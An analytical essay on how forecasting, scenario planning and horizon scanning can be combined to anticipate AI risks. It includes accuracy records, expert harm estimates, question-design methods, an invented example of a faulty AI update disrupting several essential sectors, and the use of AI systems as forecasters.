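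This one case can't settle whether scenarios or forecasts are better at anticipating AI risks. The Hugging Face break-in became the test case only because it happened, so the comparison leaves out all warnings about events that didn't happen. People have also published many warnings about AI. If there were 500, and each independently had a 1% chance of resembling a given incident this closely, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. Someone may well have described this incident more closely than the works in the table did.

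A single event is also weak evidence of a forecaster's general skill at assigning probabilities. If one forecaster had given such a break-in a 20% chance and another 5%, the event would favour the first by only 4 to 1. A better test would compare every serious AI incident over several years with the warnings and forecasts published beforehand, and count the false alarms as well as the matches.

### Forecasting abilities and forecasting harm

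People who predict well what AI systems will be able to do aren't necessarily good at predicting what harm will follow. The most direct evidence comes from an online survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI in 2025. Most of them already expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

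| Measure | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
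| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, and much better than the participants in the 2022 tournament, but their task was easier because they were looking only a year ahead. Their forecasts of revenue and public concern were much less accurate, with one too high and the other too low.

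Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score, summing the squared errors for "yes" and "no", was about 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 for saying 50% every time. These results give no evidence of forecasting skill, but three questions are too few to show a lack of it. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

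Even these questions were about ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, not about harm. When OpenAI first gave a model the higher biological rating in 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The forecasters expected OpenAI to give that rating later than it did, but nobody knows whether they also underestimated the danger.

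In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the biology experts and superforecasters thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Later testing suggested that a model had already done so. The median expert also thought that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%, an estimate that the test results can't confirm or refute.

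The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's most recent forecasts of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% to 18% by then. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than experts about extinction, but superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about these smaller disasters.

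Experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Their median estimates by 2100 were 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Nobody can check this fivefold difference directly, because only one of those conditions can come true. The median estimates by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, more than a twelvefold difference, but probabilities this small are especially hard to test.

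Political reactions have also been difficult to forecast. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The panel had anticipated this general type of event, but it happened much sooner than many members expected.

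Nardo argues that forecasters have predicted AI's abilities well largely by extending trends, and that this method won't predict how voters will react to an AI accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. That seems right, although slow social change can also be predictable. Todd notes, for example, that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI systems that forecast may have a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they match the best humans on ordinary questions but did significantly worse on conditional ones when researchers tested this about a year earlier.

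Forecasts of cybercrime will be easier to check, because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total won't show how much of the loss AI caused, but it will show whether the experts were right about the scale of a harm that AI could make worse.

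## Using the two together for advanced AI

A third position is that scanners and forecasters should divide the work. Scans and scenarios would supply the questions, and forecasters would rank the possibilities and track them as news comes in. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock made the best-known case for this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2020). They argue that scenarios often give policy-makers too broad a view of the future to act on, while forecasts show them too little of it.

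### Clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock's main example is a set of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". The United States can't prepare fully for all four. Forecasters can't say much about 2050 either, because their accuracy falls towards chance when they look three to five years ahead. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore propose a cluster of short-run questions for each scenario. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

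US intelligence agencies have watched for signals such as large troop movements since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock see several advantages in adding forecasts. Officials can use forecasts before the predicted event happens. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% in the estimated chance that China takes Taiwan would already be useful to the US Navy. Precisely worded questions stop analysts from stretching a signal to fit a scenario they already believe in, and a varied cluster of questions keeps them from relying too heavily on one signal.

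Both questions have since resolved as no. Analysts learned almost nothing from the answer about growth, because hardly anyone in 2020 expected 10% growth in 2023. They would have learned more from a threshold close to what economists expected, perhaps 6%.

People are also poor at recognising which events matter, and better wording doesn't solve this problem. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they reported. Axios' *A new science of prediction* adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later.

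*Foresight* published six commentaries alongside the essay, including one by Paul Goodwin. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report that several commentators doubted the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty. They distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which perhaps they can't. Planners turned to scenarios because they thought they had no basis for probabilities, so adding probabilities might seem to defeat the purpose of using scenarios.

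Scoblic and Tetlock answer that planners can treat the distant future as uncertain while forecasters estimate the chances of nearer events. This works for the short-run questions, but less well for linking those questions to a scenario. Suppose China has a 20% chance of seizing the island by some date if it is on the way to "Triumphant China", and a 10% chance otherwise. A seizure would double the odds of that scenario, and no seizure would cut them by about 11%. But nobody has a long enough record of similar rising powers to check the 20% and the 10%. The critics' objection therefore still applies to this step, although planners may be fairly confident about whether an event makes a scenario more or less likely.

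Another option is to rely less on likelihoods. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) argues for robust decisions, meaning policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. This approach has the same limit as general protection, since choosing an expensive policy still requires some idea of which futures are worth spending on.

### An early trial on AI

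Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of question clusters on a forecasting site called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe three scenarios for 2025 that combine rising or falling tension between the US and China with a booming or declining AI industry. Experts they consulted thought the fourth combination, falling tension and a declining industry, was unlikely, so they left it out, using a rough probability before any forecaster had given one.

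Page and colleagues broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and chose quantities to measure each predictor. About 1,000 people, most of them graduate students, had registered to forecast. Page and colleagues compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data, and divided each gap by the width of the projection's 95% range. For trade between the US and China in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing this by the range's width of $156 billion gave 0.9. Averaging that result with the figures for visas, public opinion and military flights gave 0.6 for rising tension.

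The early results favoured the two scenarios in which tension rose. Page and colleagues called this a proof of concept. They chose not to calculate a single figure for each scenario because the errors in choosing and weighting the measures would add up.

Trade in goods between the US and China came to about $656 billion in 2021, according to the US Census Bureau, close to the projection of $647 billion and far above the crowd's forecast. Relations got worse anyway, and in October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The crowd seems to have been right about tension but wrong about trade. This suggests that trade was a poor measure of tension, since even a perfect forecast of it would have led officials to expect the wrong scenario.

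Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now ended. The initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how its staff broke a broad issue into drivers, signals and questions, then recombined the forecasts into a report, index or dashboard for decision-makers. The initiative's archive lists 298 scored questions and is a good record of how accurately the crowd answered them, but accuracy on individual questions doesn't show whether the recombined forecasts described the larger issue correctly.

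### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a fuller, five-step procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. The organisers first agree on the topic, aims and time period with the people who will use the results. Experts then write scenarios, break them into drivers and signals, and turn the signals into resolvable questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful to know (those with the highest "value of information").

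In the third step, the organisers draw a map that links each question to its signal and driver, and decide which questions deserve priority. Forecasters then start answering the questions, and the organisers use their probabilities and reasons to update the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts an important assumption, the organisers revise the scenario or the map. Finally, they brief policy-makers at a point in the planning cycle when the results can still affect a decision, and then repeat the process.

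The method is still a proposal, and its designers call it exploratory. Its parts are more familiar than the full procedure. For example, the Good Judgment Project's later training covered both scenarios and probabilities. To test the full procedure, researchers would have to compare plans made with and without it.

RAND has also recommended forecasting to US intelligence analysts, as an addition to scenario planning and other methods they already use (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*). For AI governance, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that researchers who rely on forecasts should also compare strategies across several plausible futures.

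### Looking for better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested one way of finding informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate substantially. Participants could build a tree by imagining that one of these events had happened and naming what to look for next.

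McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of a "yes" to each question and how each answer would change their view of the extinction risk. The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

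One of the best questions was about AI systems taking away people's rights or access to services, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% on a scale where 100% means the answer would settle the matter. The platforms' best question scored 0.28%.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The score also measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do until questions start resolving in 2030, and even then it may be unclear whether they were right to. The experiment still shows that interviews can produce questions that skilled forecasters consider much more informative, although the sample was small. The procedure is expensive, and McCaslin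 and colleagues recommend the full version only for very important topics.

It can be unclear whether a signal should raise or lower the estimated risk. The experts in this study thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems took away people's rights in the way described. But an early disaster might persuade governments to act. In the institute's project with worried and unworried forecasters, the worried ones said that a series of escalating disasters would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly for that reason. Members of the public can now answer ten questions on the same subject in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

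*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for warning signs in the technology itself. Experts list the milestones that would lead to a worrying event, draw arrows to show which milestones depend on which, and pick out the ones that many others depend on. The paper calls the milestones they pick out "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took milestones from interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning. They drew the map's arrows themselves and chose three possible canaries. One was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it when new information arrives. They say that the map is far from definitive and that the method needs testing by tracking its predictions. An earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), reported a first attempt,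 and a 2024 anthology still presented the method as a proposal.

AI systems have since become much better at mathematics and programming, but people could still argue about whether any of them has "flexible memory". A canary is only useful if people can agree when it has arrived, so the map's makers would need to choose a test and a score for each canary.

Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration was bots that manipulate voters. They assumed that the main obstacle was the bots' poor command of language, which often revealed that they were machines. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but much less AI propaganda appeared than Kokotajlo predicted in his 2021 scenario. So a canary can be a good sign of what AI systems can do without being a good sign of harm. Someone must also choose the worrying event beforehand, so the method can't replace a scan. Cremer and Whittlestone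 add that publishing a map of what AI research still needs could speed up that research.

### An invented example

Suppose a government runs a horizon scan, and the panel warns that banks, hospitals and power companies increasingly depend on a few AI models, so one faulty update could stop them all at once. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

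The organisers first break the issue into drivers and choose a signal for each:

| Driver | Signal |
|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | More operators report essential tasks that their staff can't do without it |
| Concentration | One provider's share of those tasks rises |
| Simultaneous updates | Providers stop letting customers stay on an older version of a model |
| Lack of a fallback | Operators hold fewer drills in which staff work without AI |

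They then turn the signal for concentration into a resolvable question, with forecasting to close on 31 December 2027:

> Will the government's 2027 survey of essential services show that at least 40% of respondents rely on the same AI provider for a task they could not carry on for 24 hours without that provider? The question resolves as yes if the published results show 40.0% or more for any one provider, including services bought through resellers, and as no otherwise. It is void if the government has not published results from at least 120 operators by 31 March 2028.

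They write another question about the failure itself:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a provider's change to an AI model interrupt essential services for at least four hours on the same day in two or more of these sectors: banking, hospitals, electricity, telecommunications and transport? The question resolves as yes if a report by the provider or a regulator, published by 31 March 2028, names the change as the main cause, and otherwise as no. Deliberate attacks do not count.

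The question about the failure could go wrong in the same way as the one about North Korea's missile. If the provider never admits the cause and no regulator investigates, the question resolves as no even though the services stopped. The organisers could reduce this risk by appointing a panel to decide the cause, but the resolution would then depend more on judgement.

Before forecasting begins, ministers agree on how they will respond. If the combined forecast puts the chance of one provider reaching 40% at 60% or more for 30 days, or the question resolves as yes, the regulator will require every operator to maintain a tested fallback and AI providers to release updates to one sector at a time. The same rules will take effect immediately if a faulty update interrupts services in two sectors. The finance ministry sets aside the money in advance.

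An agreement like this addresses Spokojny's complaint that policy-makers ignored the forecasts they had paid for. But it gives people a reason to manipulate the forecasts. An AI provider, for example, might want to keep the figure below 60%. Page and colleagues recognised this danger and thought organisers could best deal with it case by case. The 30-day condition would make a brief run of dishonest forecasts less useful, but it would also delay the response to real news.

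### What an answer is worth

The government can estimate whether a question is worth asking. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a faulty update will cause a serious failure across several sectors in the three years after the survey. The question about concentration has a 20% chance of being answered "yes", which would raise the estimate to 30%. A "no" would lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

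If the harm is valued at 100 units and full protection costs 20, the government would not pay for protection without the survey, because the expected harm is only 10. With the survey, it would protect after a "yes", when the expected harm is 30, and do nothing after a "no", when the expected harm is 5. Its expected cost would then be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. The survey reduces the expected cost from 10 to 8, so if a unit is $10 million, the government should be willing to spend up to $20 million on the survey and the forecasts.

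The 60% threshold in the agreed response comes from the same figures. If q is the forecast chance of a "yes", the risk is 5% + 25% × q. Protection is worth its cost when this risk exceeds 20%, which happens when q is above 60%.

The value of the question depends heavily on what protection costs:

| Cost of protection | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Protect | 0 |
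| 10 | Either | 4 |
| 20 | Don't protect | 2 |
| 35 | Don't protect | 0 |

The answer changes the government's estimate of the risk by the same amount in every row. In the first and last rows, the answer is worthless because the government would make the same choice either way. The score that McCaslin and colleagues used measures only how much people's beliefs change, so a question can score well without helping anyone make a decision.

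The answer also has to arrive in time. Suppose half the danger would have passed by the time the survey came out. Even after a "yes", protection would then prevent an expected harm of only 15, less than its cost of 20, so the question would be worth nothing. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), shows how serious the delay can be when the subject is secret. It includes a question on whether the US or China will have integrated an artificial neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged by what is public in 2038. The ten extra years make a correct resolution more likely, but officials who need to know in 2028 will have only the forecast.

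### How the combination fails

Some issues never become forecasting questions. In the invented example, hospital staff might gradually stop checking an AI system's output. This could make a faulty update much more dangerous, but it is hard to choose a measurement and a date that would settle whether it has happened. If the organisers keep only issues with forecasts, they will drop this one. Ranking questions by value makes this more likely, because nobody can calculate the value of an unwritten question.

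People who understand an issue differently may also need different questions. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often think in different basic terms, so a shared set of conditional questions may miss what divides them. For example, an engineer might see the danger of a faulty update as a testing problem while an economist sees it as a lack of competition, so each could find the other's questions irrelevant even if they are well written.

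Forecasters' preferences can narrow the list further. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams favours mid-range forecasts of quantities over yes-or-no questions about rare events. A government that strictly followed this preference would learn much more about moderate changes than about disasters.

Many small questions can still miss the issue. The worried and unworried forecasters expected little from even their best questions. Adding more may not help much, since the answers to twenty questions about how quickly companies adopt AI would probably all follow the same trend. The failure might instead come from a cloud computing company that several AI providers rely on and that none of the questions mentions.

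Probabilities can also make an incomplete list look authoritative. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for essential services to fail together, each with a 1% chance a year. If the scan found five and the forecasters estimated their probabilities perfectly, a minister would see a total annual risk of about 5%, when the true figure is about 18%. A plain list of the five might mislead her too, but it would be less likely to make her think that someone had measured the whole risk.

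The estimate of total risk can instead be too high if the people who wrote the scenarios also make the forecasts, since working through detailed scenarios inflated the estimates of Tetlock's experts. Organisers can reduce this effect by giving forecasters the questions without the scenarios and asking a separate group to estimate the total risk directly.

### Keeping a register without scores

One remedy is to keep a register of issues that have no forecasting questions and review it on fixed dates. Each entry would contain a short description, the reason nobody has written a question, a person responsible for it, and what would have to change before a question became possible. At each review, the group would write a question, keep the entry as it is, or remove it and record why. Fixed dates matter because busy officials can easily forget an issue when there are no forecast updates to remind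 them of it.

The entry on hospital staff might begin with "nobody measures how often staff check the system's advice". Six months later, a hospital might publish such a measurement, and the group could then write a forecasting question about it. If no measurement appeared, the government could still ask hospitals to hold drills without AI, since that doesn't require a probability.

Reviewing a register of 40 entries twice a year means 80 entry reviews. If someone spends two hours preparing each one and eight people discuss it for 20 minutes, the total is about 370 hours, roughly a fifth of one person's working year. A government can spare the time, but a small research group might have to choose between the register and several good forecasting questions.

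The larger drawback is that the register's quality can't be measured with a score. Officials may fear being blamed for removing an entry that later matters, so the list could grow until nobody reads it. People might also use it to keep their favourite warnings away from forecasters. A limit of 40 entries would force the group to compare issues, because adding one to a full list would mean removing another. The organisers should keep a record of removed entries so that outside judges can grade the register later. This kind of register is a suggestion and has not been tested.

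### AI systems as forecasters and scanners

AI systems could make much of this work cheaper, but the best human forecasters still outperformed them in the comparisons available by May 2026. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus ran four contests in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs answered the same questions. The professionals won all four, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

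AI programs already forecast better than most members of the public. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, while GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). Extending the trend suggested that AI systems would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus's own trend pointed to June 2027. These dates assume steady progress. Human forecasters now use AI too, and in one experiment with 991 people, access to an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

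Several papers claim that AI systems have already matched superforecasters. Some of this evidence comes from questions whose answers were already known at the time of testing. A system may have had access to the answer through its training data or a misdated web page, and instructing it to ignore such information doesn't work well. In one study, Brier scores differed by 52% between systems told to ignore the information and systems that didn't have it. Tests on questions about the future avoid this problem, but researchers have to wait for the results.

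Conditional questions matter more in a combined method than the usual forecasting contest suggests. Forecasters have to estimate how much a "yes" to a question about one provider's market share would raise the risk of a failure across several sectors, and AI systems have done worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Using AI to forecast AI risks also creates a problem of its own, because if the government's forecasting system ran on the same model as the banks and hospitals, a faulty update could disable the warning system too.

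AI systems can write many questions. ForecastBench generates about half of its questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and Metaculus runs a series of automatically generated short-term questions that many builders of forecasting programs find useful for testing. These questions are easy to resolve, but writing them doesn't require deciding what would help a minister. Forethought's *Design sketches* proposes a system that would turn a question in ordinary language into a precise one and then forecast the answer. Metaculus has also used AI to map drivers and questions for a topic about AI agents, which shows that AI can produce such a map but not that its questions are well chosen.

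There is much less evidence on AI systems as scanners. They can read far more than a human panel, but they learn mostly from what people have written, so they may do worse with an issue that hardly anyone has written about. Axios notes that AI models for prediction performed poorly early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they had been trained only on normal behaviour.

Researchers could test an AI system's horizon scanning by running it alongside the next human panel and having judges grade both lists blind several years later. Giving a current system the instructions from the 2020 bioengineering scan would not be a reliable test, because its training data may include what happened afterwards. A simpler early check would be to ask the panel how many of the issues the system listed were new to them.

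Forecasts are already cheap. The 15 best programs in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent an average of about $1.40 per question. At that rate, forecasting five questions on each of the 83 candidate issues in the 2020 bioengineering scan would cost less than $600. A panel could then see probabilities for the whole long list before choosing what to discuss. This would improve on a blended score, which doesn't show how likely each issue is.

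But someone would still have to choose those 415 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute needed more than 20 interviews to find 75 good ones. AI systems may reduce that work by proposing many questions and estimating how much each answer would change a forecast. They can't identify which answers would change a government's decision unless officials say what they can do, what it would cost and which harms they most want to prevent. For most governments, getting this information from officials is likely to take more effort than buying the forecasts.
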